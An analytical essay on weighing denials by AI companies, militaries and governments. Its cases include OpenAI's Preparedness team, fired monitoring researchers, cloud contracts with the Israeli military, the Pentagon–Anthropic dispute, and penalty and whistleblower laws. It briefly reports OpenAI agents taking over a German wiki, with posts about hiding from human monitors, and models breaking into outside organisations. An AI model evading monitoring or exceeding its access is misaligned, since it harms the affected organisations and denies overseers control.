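OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which is based on that report, now opens with a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, dated 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

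The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on much of what changed, but they dispute whether "disbanded" is the right word for it. The Financial Times wrote that responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk had gone to senior staff in existing teams, and OpenAI's description of its leaders is consistent with that. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, had moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

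People who think OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team can point out that the team's leader has moved on, that other groups now hold parts of its work, and that OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. But nobody appears to have lost a job, and one executive still oversees all of the work. In early August OpenAI also slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical. This shows that somebody was still doing Preparedness's job, but the company didn't say who had made the decision.

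The denial is narrow, because it disputes the words "shut down" but not the reported reorganisation. Whether it is true depends on facts that OpenAI could easily publish, such as whether a team called Preparedness still has its own staff and who leads it. Without them the case is unresolved. For anyone worried about dangerous models, it matters more who can now stop a release, and the answer could be reassuring or alarming whether or not the team still exists. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It left its original text in place under the denial, including the sentence that OpenAI "shut down" the team, so readers can compare the two accounts.

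### Three dismissed safety researchers

In early October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. About a week later they published a letter, and Balesni wrote on X that the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". AFP's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded within hours. The company said that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it did not dismiss employees "for raising concerns" and never had.

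Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a company rule while trying to make its models safer, in which case OpenAI could say it fired them for the breach while they say it fired them for their safety work. The best test is whether OpenAI would have fired someone who broke the same rule for another reason, such as to win over a customer. Outsiders would need the investigation's findings and the company's record of past discipline to judge that.

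The timing gives the researchers' account some support. OpenAI dismissed them less than three months after the Hugging Face breach, while members of both parties in Congress were pressing the company for answers. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal had warned that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable", and had cited a post on X by Korbak. If OpenAI resented this attention, it had a motive to dismiss them. But Korbak kept the job for roughly three weeks after the letter, which fits OpenAI's claim that something else led to the dismissals, although an investigation begun in annoyance could also take three weeks.

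The case is unresolved. OpenAI's denial carries little weight, because the company would almost certainly have issued it whether or not it was true. Its claim that it has never dismissed anyone for this reason is slightly more informative than its claim about these three decisions, because a single well-documented case from any year would disprove it. The researchers' account also calls for some skepticism, since people who lose their jobs usually prefer an honourable explanation, and the three may not know everything the company considered.

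Outsiders will be able to check the part of the dispute that concerns independent auditors. The three fired employees urged OpenAI to keep its promise to host the auditors permanently, and feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending that work. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. If it signs the contracts and gives the assessors real access, that fear will look mistaken, but this won't show why it fired the three.

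The researchers also wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling" the company's open culture. The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI's denial is true, because most of the researchers' former colleagues can't check it either. Employees who fear for their jobs are less likely to contradict a false statement, so OpenAI's later denials would deserve less weight.

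## Denials about military uses of AI and restricted chips

Armies seldom leave public evidence of how they use AI, unlike OpenAI's agents, whose posts on a German wiki anyone could read. If an officer uses an AI tool to pick a target or search phone calls, the record stays on a military network, and people who reveal it can go to prison.

Armed forces also hide harmless facts, because adversaries read their statements. The Soviet officials who wanted to keep Americans away from the lasers at Sary Shagan were hiding old equipment. A refusal to let outsiders look is therefore weaker evidence against an army than against most companies.

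The companies that supply armies often can't see how their products are used either. Cloud providers usually promise not to read what customers store with them, and some of their staff may not be allowed to tell them what they know. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who receive information from the government that they may not share with Google. So a Google spokesperson could sincerely deny something that several Google employees know to be true.

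People also disagree about what counts as "autonomous", "surveillance" or "targeting", so a government can deny conducting surveillance, for example, while doing what most readers would call surveillance.

### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry cloud storage and AI services, including translation. On 15 May 2025, after press reports and staff protests, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its AI or its cloud platform, Azure, to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company wrote in the same post that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or in clouds that other companies ran for the ministry. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick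 (2025) covered the post as an acknowledgment that Microsoft had sold AI to the Israeli military during the war.

On 6 August three news organisations published a joint investigation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters had 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, along with leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza.

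Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians, and that claims about its leadership's involvement were false. After publication, the Israeli army said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with" the army on storing or processing data.

Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft cut off some services to one unit of the ministry. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access".

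These events contradict the army's denial, unless buying storage from a company doesn't count as working with it on storage. Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the ministry with cloud services, and the September review found the storage.

Microsoft's May statement was true but misleading. The company may well have found nothing, but the September evidence came from its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which are the kind of material it could also have searched in May. Microsoft's defence is that the August allegations were "additional and precise". An investigator who knows to look for a huge store of audio files in the Netherlands would notice a storage bill that would mean little to someone looking for harm in Gaza.

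It is unresolved whether Azure helped anyone choose bombing targets. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not change the factual findings. Davies and Abraham (2026) date the summary to 4 June 2026 in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files.

It is also unresolved what Microsoft knew. The leaked documents show that Unit 8200 told the company it planned to move up to 70% of the unit's data to Azure, including top secret material. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and could easily have guessed the rest. If so, the denial of awareness may have been accurate for the head office but wrong for the subsidiary. The reforms Microsoft announced in June 2026 include a closer look at how it manages employees' security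 clearances in certain countries.

### What "we found no evidence" is worth

A company that says "we found no evidence" is describing the result of a search. The statement can be accurate even if the allegation is true, so it is very hard to disprove. Its weight as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find something if the allegation were true, as with the UN inspections in Iraq.

For an allegation that a reader thinks is 30% likely, the table compares a company that reports everything it finds with one that hides half.

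| Chance that the search would find evidence of a true allegation | Probability after "no evidence", if the company reports everything | Probability after "no evidence", if it hides half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 50% | 18% | 24% |
| 90% | 4% | 19% |

The speaker's honesty matters a great deal in the bottom row but makes no difference in the top row, because a search that couldn't have found anything carries no information, whoever reports it. When a search is weak, it is more useful to ask what it could have found than whether the company is trustworthy, though readers tend to ask about trustworthiness first.

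Microsoft's first review probably belongs near the top of the table. It examined the company's own records, missed what a second examination of such records found within six weeks, and couldn't cover the ministry's own servers. Reading the customer's files would have been a far stronger search. Microsoft has a good reason not to do that, since hospitals and banks use the same service and want the same privacy, but that doesn't make the review's result more informative.

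Microsoft at least published the limits of its review along with the result. Most people saw only the headline, but anyone who read as far as the second-to-last paragraph could work out that the review was weak evidence about the army's own systems.

Suppliers also have an incentive not to check how their products are used, because they can then keep issuing sincere denials and, if the story proves true, say they didn't know. The penalty in the denial game falls on speakers who make false statements, so a company that has arranged to know nothing avoids it. Microsoft's second review suggests, though, that suppliers are seldom completely ignorant, since storage volumes, locations and spending on AI were all visible without opening any files.

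### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Nvidia has a similar difficulty with its chips. American export rules restrict sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but buyers elsewhere may pass them on. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of such diversion. Starting in August 2025, American prosecutors charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

Smuggling doesn't imply that Nvidia itself did anything wrong, because a manufacturer can obey every export rule while its customers' customers break them.

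Whether Huang's statement was true is unresolved. The first charges came about three months later, so investigators may already have had some evidence when Huang spoke, but that wouldn't show that Nvidia knew of it. Nvidia earns more when governments worry less about where its chips go, so Huang had a commercial reason to make the statement whether or not it was true. Without some way of tracking chips after sale, Nvidia could see only part of their route, so its "no evidence" covered only that part.

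### How Google described Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. Google described the contract in reassuring terms but did not say that it had looked and found nothing. Journalists later obtained documents that could be compared with Google's description.

Google has often said that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relating to weapons or intelligence services, as quoted in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (KQED and Breese, 2026) quotes a version that reads "highly sensitive or classified military workloads", a denial that would not cover ordinary military work.

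In either version, "directed at" describes what the contract is for, and a customer can use a service for something else. According to a contract overview on the Israeli government's procurement site, the government may make any use of any service in the supplier's catalogue. In internal reports obtained by The Intercept, Google expected unclassified work from both the defence ministry and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and assigned classified work to a separate contract code-named "Natrolite". Google's statement that Nimbus wasn't meant for classified work was therefore accurate but misleading, because the company may have been doing that work under the other contract. Google didn't answer when the reporters asked about Natrolite.

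The evidence against Google's second claim is stronger. In 2024 Google said that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and linked to the public versions. The overview contradicts the claim about the Terms of Service, because it states that a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" are the only terms that apply. The finance ministry calls the adjusted terms confidential, so it is unclear how much they differ from the standard ones. The government did accept the Acceptable Use Policy. Google's staff rated the risk of a breach as relatively low because the Israeli government "should not be posting harmful content itself", which suggests they had in mind things like viruses and sexual images.

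Before Google won the contract, an internal company report predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the service, and noted that Google would not be allowed to restrict what the defence ministry moved to the service. When reporters put the documents to Google in 2024, a spokesperson did not deny their contents, but replied that the company had "been very clear about the Nimbus contract" and that nothing had changed. Another spokesperson sent the same words in 2025.

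In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported a clause under which Google and Amazon would secretly signal to Israel if a foreign court ordered them to hand over its data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Google as saying that the idea it would evade its legal obligations was "categorically wrong". Google rejected a conclusion drawn from the clause but didn't say there whether the clause exists. Nobody has publicly shown that either company received such an order, so whether Google would evade one is unresolved.

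The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a customer with an Israeli army email address who asked Google in July 2024 for help in getting its Gemini AI model to recognise soldiers and armoured vehicles in aerial video. Google didn't dispute that it had answered, but said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, "which makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". According to The Washington Post, Google's video analysis service gives 1,000 free minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute for tracking objects. At those rates, $200 a month covers about 39 hours of footage. Gemini may cost more or less than that service, but 39 hours of drone video isn't obviously meaningless, especially to a contractor who is testing whether the tool works. Google's claim will remain unresolved until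 it defines "meaningful".

### The Israeli army's reply about Lavender

On 3 April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people for assassination in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). The outlets had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officials, who put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, according to ThePrint. The system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or allied groups.

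The army replied the same day, and the Guardian printed its statement in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quote the main sentences. The table covers each claim in those sentences separately.

| What the army denied | What could still be true |
|---|---|
| It uses an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" | Software proposes names and an analyst approves them |
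| It uses an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist | Very little, if Lavender estimates how likely someone is to be a militant |
| Lavender is a "system", rather than a database for cross-referencing intelligence | A model ranks or fills in the entries in the database |
| Lavender is a list of "confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" | It is a list of unconfirmed suspects whom officers then approve as targets |

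Three of the four denials are narrow. The last one depends on what "confirmed" means, because the press had alleged that officers barely checked the names. The army's statement that information systems are "merely tools for analysts" doesn't establish how long an analyst looked at each name before approving it, and none of the sentences in the table addresses the error rate.

The denial about prediction is the strongest of the four. A Lavender record with a score beside a person's name would disprove it. +972 Magazine later described another Israeli tool, "noisy message", that rates Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seem. This doesn't strictly contradict the army, since the tool scores messages rather than people. But officers who read the ratings presumably also care who sent the messages.

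The army didn't dispute that Lavender exists, and UPI (2024) reported that four days later a spokesman defended its use. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But outside critics and defenders can't inspect the tools, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems. It is unresolved whether the army is right to deny that it uses AI to identify or predict militants. Readers can safely conclude from the reply that the army has the database and that analysts use it in choosing targets, because the army had every reason to deny both if it could.

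### What the Pentagon said it did not want

The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic produced an unusual denial, which concerned intentions rather than acts. Claude had been in use on American defence networks since late 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the policy for Claude's government version would have ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered that every contract for AI services include such a clause, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

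On 26 February the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)". According to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, Parnell also denied wanting to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", called the story fake, and asked Anthropic to allow use for all lawful purposes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this alongside Anthropic's complaint that the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use.

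The words in brackets, "which is illegal", matter most. If mass surveillance is illegal by definition, no legal activity counts as mass surveillance, and a contract for all lawful purposes can't permit it. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, was worried about legal activity. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. The Spokesman-Review cites a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that described how US agencies treat such purchases as publicly available information. People briefed on the negotiations said the Pentagon was still asking on the last day to use Claude to analyse commercial bulk data of this kind. If they are right, the denial about surveillance was true but misleading,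 because most people would call such analysis mass surveillance whether or not a court would.

The denial about weapons has a similar gap. Amodei used "fully autonomous" for weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Parnell's phrase "without human involvement" might leave out any weapon that a person switches on. Anthropic had not ruled out fully autonomous weapons permanently. The Decoder, drawing on the Atlantic, reports that the company objected that current models weren't good enough and offered to help make the weapons more reliable.

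The contracts that other companies signed show that the Pentagon avoided binding itself, but not what it intended. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among those that accepted "any lawful purpose" or similar terms for classified work. Google's contract, signed in April, includes language on what its AI "should not be used for". The Next Web describes this language as advisory, and the phrase "appropriate human oversight and control" as undefined.

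If the Pentagon had no interest in these uses, it should have found it easy to agree not to pursue them, so its refusal is some evidence of interest. But the department also objected on principle to letting any supplier limit military decisions. A reader might think it 30% likely that the Pentagon planned one of the disputed uses. If a department with such plans would reject the restriction 95% of the time, and one without them 60% of the time, the rejection raises that probability to 40%. In the Pentagon's favor, it had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for almost a year without objecting, and Amodei knew of no case in which they had got in the way.

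After the deadline passed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company. In March the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures, partly because the department's own records listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason. In August a judge ruled the label "illegal and baseless", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). But Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon four weeks later.

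Those cases were about the punishment and did not resolve the denial about weapons. It may remain unresolved for a long time, because settling it would require showing whether a classified weapons programme exists.

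## Legal penalties and insiders who can contradict a denial

Courts and regulators can demand records from a company more easily than from a defence ministry with classified programmes, and they can fine the company for a false statement. In the denial game, some guilty parties stop denying once the expected penalty, *pF*, exceeds (1 − *q*)*B*. Here *p* is the chance that somebody exposes the lie, *F* is the penalty, *q* is how likely the allegation looked beforehand, and *B* is the value of a fully believed denial. A law can raise either *p* or *F*. For AI developers, raising *p* is probably more important, because most of the new fines are tiny compared with what a developer can gain by being believed.

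### Basic's shareholders and the price of a false denial

The most developed American penalty comes from Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under a 1934 law. It forbids untrue statements of material facts, and omissions that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling any security. The shareholders who sued Basic over its merger denials relied on this rule. They had sold their shares before the board endorsed an offer of $46 a share in December 1978.

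The rule covers only material facts. For something that may not happen, such as a merger, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges in 1988 to consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. The Court also rejected a lower court's view that denying merger talks makes them material even if they would otherwise be too preliminary to matter. A developer would therefore probably not break the rule by falsely denying a brief dip in the quality of its chatbot's answers, but it might by falsely denying a serious risk of having to withdraw its main product.

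The Court also let the shareholders sue as a group without proving that each had read the denials. It reasoned that the share price in a well-developed market reflects public statements, so people who trade at that price rely on those statements indirectly. This makes *F* much larger, because a company may owe money to everyone who traded at the wrong price. Justice Byron White objected that the decision came close to insuring investors against losses.

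"No comment" is still lawful, because the Court treated it as silence, which is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked Basic's lawyer what was wrong with that answer. The lawyer replied that companies would do investors a disservice by keeping quiet when they honestly knew of nothing behind a movement in their shares. An innocent company that stays silent does lose a chance to clear itself. But, as in the denial game, the denials that companies do issue deserve more weight when silence is also acceptable.

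Rule 10b-5 applies to any security, so it already covers a private developer that sells shares. Filing with the SEC, as Anthropic did in 2026, adds regular disclosure duties, and a company can't always lawfully stay silent on the subjects they cover. Investors can also sue as a group much more easily once the shares trade publicly. So when Anthropic's spokesperson wrote in November that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", the company took a larger legal risk than a private rival would have with the same words, if the truth would have mattered to investors.

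The penalty can take years to arrive. In 1988, ten years after Basic's last denial, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the company had committed fraud. An executive who expects to leave within a few years may not worry much about a judgment that far off.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, bans some false denials by AI developers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer of the largest models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

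The ban covers misleading statements, so a literally true sentence can still violate it. But it concerns only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. Anthropic's denials about the quality of Claude's answers fall outside the ban. OpenAI's statement that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" comes closer, because the team assessed catastrophic risks, and a court might decide that the statement was about how the company manages them.

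The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A California Legislature analysis lists the changes that weakened the bill, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million and the addition of the good-faith exception.

New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same ban. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The caps were previously $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

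Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover" incidents like OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki. The definitions largely support him, since most require a death, an injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the wiki posts were about hiding from human monitors, so a prosecutor could argue that the exception applies. OpenAI could answer that swapping test answers on a nearly abandoned website doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

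A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on false statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Basic's lawyer made a similar argument about mergers. The argument is weaker for SB 53 because the law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, though they can still refuse to discuss a particular allegation.

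### What developers tell Brussels

The European Union's main penalty concerns what developers tell regulators. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds include deliberately or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for misleading national authorities.

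So a false denial to a newspaper carries no penalty under these provisions, but repeating it in reply to a formal request from the European Commission could bring a large fine. A denial would be much stronger evidence if readers knew that the company had given the Commission the same answer. They usually can't find out because the Commission's AI Office, which oversees these companies, publishes nothing, according to The Next Web.

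The EU did at least receive OpenAI's report on the wiki, and the Commission was investigating the incident by 7 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Providers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst, according to Nolan. But it is unclear whether the wiki counted. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the deadlines in the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed cover security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki doesn't fit neatly into either category.

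Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. If the report reached the EU before OpenAI replied to Congress, the company's reply omitted something it had already told a regulator. If the report arrived only after Reuters asked about the wiki, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is willing to volunteer bad news.

### Enforcement so far

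Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has barely begun. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the AI Office's first moves against OpenAI and Anthropic, over incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the office sent both companies formal requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI says the model behind the Hugging Face breach was internal and never on the market.

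California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and then served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on these allegations. They go well beyond a single false denial, so the suit may not test SB 53's ban even if the state wins.

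### Could these fines change what companies say?

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a market value of $200 billion. Readers think an allegation is 30% likely to be true, and one false denial in ten leads to the largest possible penalty. For the shareholder suit, suppose the denial hides news that would have cut the share price by 1%, and a tenth of the shares change hands before the truth comes out. Together, the buyers then overpay by $200 million.

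| Source of the penalty | Largest penalty | Expected penalty | Denials carry information only if being believed is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $143,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $429,000 |
| California, before the cut | $10 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Shareholder suit | $200 million | $20 million | $29 million |
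| EU, misleading the Commission | $600 million | $60 million | $86 million |

If an allegation puts a $50 million contract at risk, a guilty company would start to hesitate to lie when the expected penalty reached $35 million. California's fine would reach that level only if a court counted about 350 separate violations. The shareholder suit alone falls short. The European fine is large enough to make the denial fully reliable, but only if the company makes the denial to the Commission as well as the press. If being believed is worth $1 billion, the threshold is $700 million, and none of these penalties alone would reach it even if exposure were certain.

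Even a small penalty gives a denial some weight if innocent companies sometimes decline to comment. In that version of the game, readers think guilt is less likely after a denial than after silence, and the gap between the two probabilities is *pF*/*B*. For the $50 million contract, California's fine produces a gap of 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to notice. The shareholder suit produces a gap of 40 points, which could matter a great deal.

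SB 53 may do more by raising *p* than through its fines. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, by default every three months. If they redact a document the law requires them to publish, they must keep the full text for five years. If such records raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 20%, the expected cost of the shareholder suit would rise by $20 million, 200 times the expected fine under SB 53.

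### Testimony and court records

After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions, and the company could answer only some of them and withhold its logs. A subpoena is harder to refuse, and a lawsuit lets each side demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The court record in the Basic case included a plan from October 1976, a year before Basic's first denial, in which the eventual buyer listed the objective "Acquire Basic Inc. $30 million". The plan doesn't show what Basic knew at the time, but a reporter would have been very unlikely to get hold of it.

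Lying to Congress is a crime, but prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Prosecutors never charged James Clapper, who said he hadn't thought of the phone programme when he answered the Senate. Witnesses can also protect themselves with phrases like "to my knowledge", so a careful answer under oath may deny less than a press release does.

Personal penalties still have one advantage over corporate fines, because an executive usually gains much less from a denial than the company does. Suppose a believed denial would protect an executive's $2 million bonus, and readers again think the allegation 30% likely. An expected personal loss of $1.4 million is then enough to make a guilty executive hesitate. If the executive would pay $30 million to stay out of prison, a 5% chance of conviction creates an expected loss of that size. A $30 million fine would do little to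 deter a company with $1 billion at stake.

### Who inside a company may speak

Most of what outsiders have learned against these companies' wishes came from people who worked for them. SB 53 protects some of these people. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

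California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see an alarming log would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protection, according to the legislature's analysis. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to those made to journalists or outside auditors. New York's act has no section protecting employees.

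The protection is strong for those it covers. If a worker shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it would have dismissed the three safety researchers who lost their jobs in 2026 anyway. OpenAI could be required to prove this only if they had made a protected report, and their public letter doesn't count as one.

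Contracts can work in the opposite direction. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff, as reported by Shah, in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*. Their letter, which Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave to Reuters, alleged that:

- employees had to waive their federal right to compensation for whistleblowing
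- they needed the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators
- a ban on disparaging the company made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. The SEC said that it doesn't comment on "the existence or nonexistence" of a whistleblower's submission, a standard neither-confirm-nor-deny reply. This left the letter's allegations unsettled, and they came from people in dispute with the company. But terms like those alleged would reduce the risk of exposure even if no court ever enforced them, because most employees would rather not break a clause to find out whether it is valid.

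### How silencing staff weakens a true denial

Suppose 20 employees know whether an allegation is true, and each decides independently whether to contradict a false denial in public. Suppose also that the penalty for an exposed lie is 150 on a scale where full belief is worth 100, and that readers start at 30%.

| Chance that each employee would speak | Chance that someone exposes a false denial | Expected penalty | Reader's belief in the allegation after a denial |
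|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 96 | 4% |
| 4% | 56% | 84 | 16% |
| 2% | 33% | 50 | 30% |
| 1% | 18% | 27 | 30% |

A contract that cuts each person's chance of speaking out from 5% to 2% makes the company's denials worthless as evidence. This also hurts an innocent company, whose true denial is now worth 70 instead of 96. An innocent company that expects more allegations therefore has a selfish reason to release its staff from such agreements and to publish the release, because readers who don't know about it will assume the staff are still bound.

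Letting staff speak freely also helps readers even if the penalty deters nobody. Suppose every guilty company denies, and a reader waits a year without hearing any employee contradict the denial. If each of the 20 employees had a 5% chance of speaking out against a false denial, the probability of guilt falls from 30% to 13%. If each had only a 1% chance, the probability of guilt falls to 26%.

Employees influence each other's decisions to speak out. One person who speaks out without being punished may encourage others, while a public dismissal can silence a whole team. Twenty people who have the same manager and the same fear of losing their shares may therefore give a reader no more evidence than two or three independent witnesses. Staff can also be sincerely wrong, as when an engineer who saw one alarming log contradicts a true denial. A company whose staff speak openly therefore needs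 some way to show outsiders the rest of the records.

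## Inspections, technical proof and costly action

A company that denies an allegation can offer outsiders its records. But most denials claim that something did not happen, and a few clean records do little to prove that, because the incriminating one may be somewhere else. A developer that says it never trained on a newspaper's archive has to show that the archive is missing from everything it used. One that says it had no other incidents is making a claim about every log it keeps. Checking a denial therefore depends largely on checking that the records are complete.

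### "We did not train on this data"

Publishers who suspect a developer of training on their work can try a membership test. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and these probabilities tend to be higher in text it was trained on. The tester compares the model's probabilities for the disputed text with those for similar text that can't have been in the training data, such as articles written after training ended.

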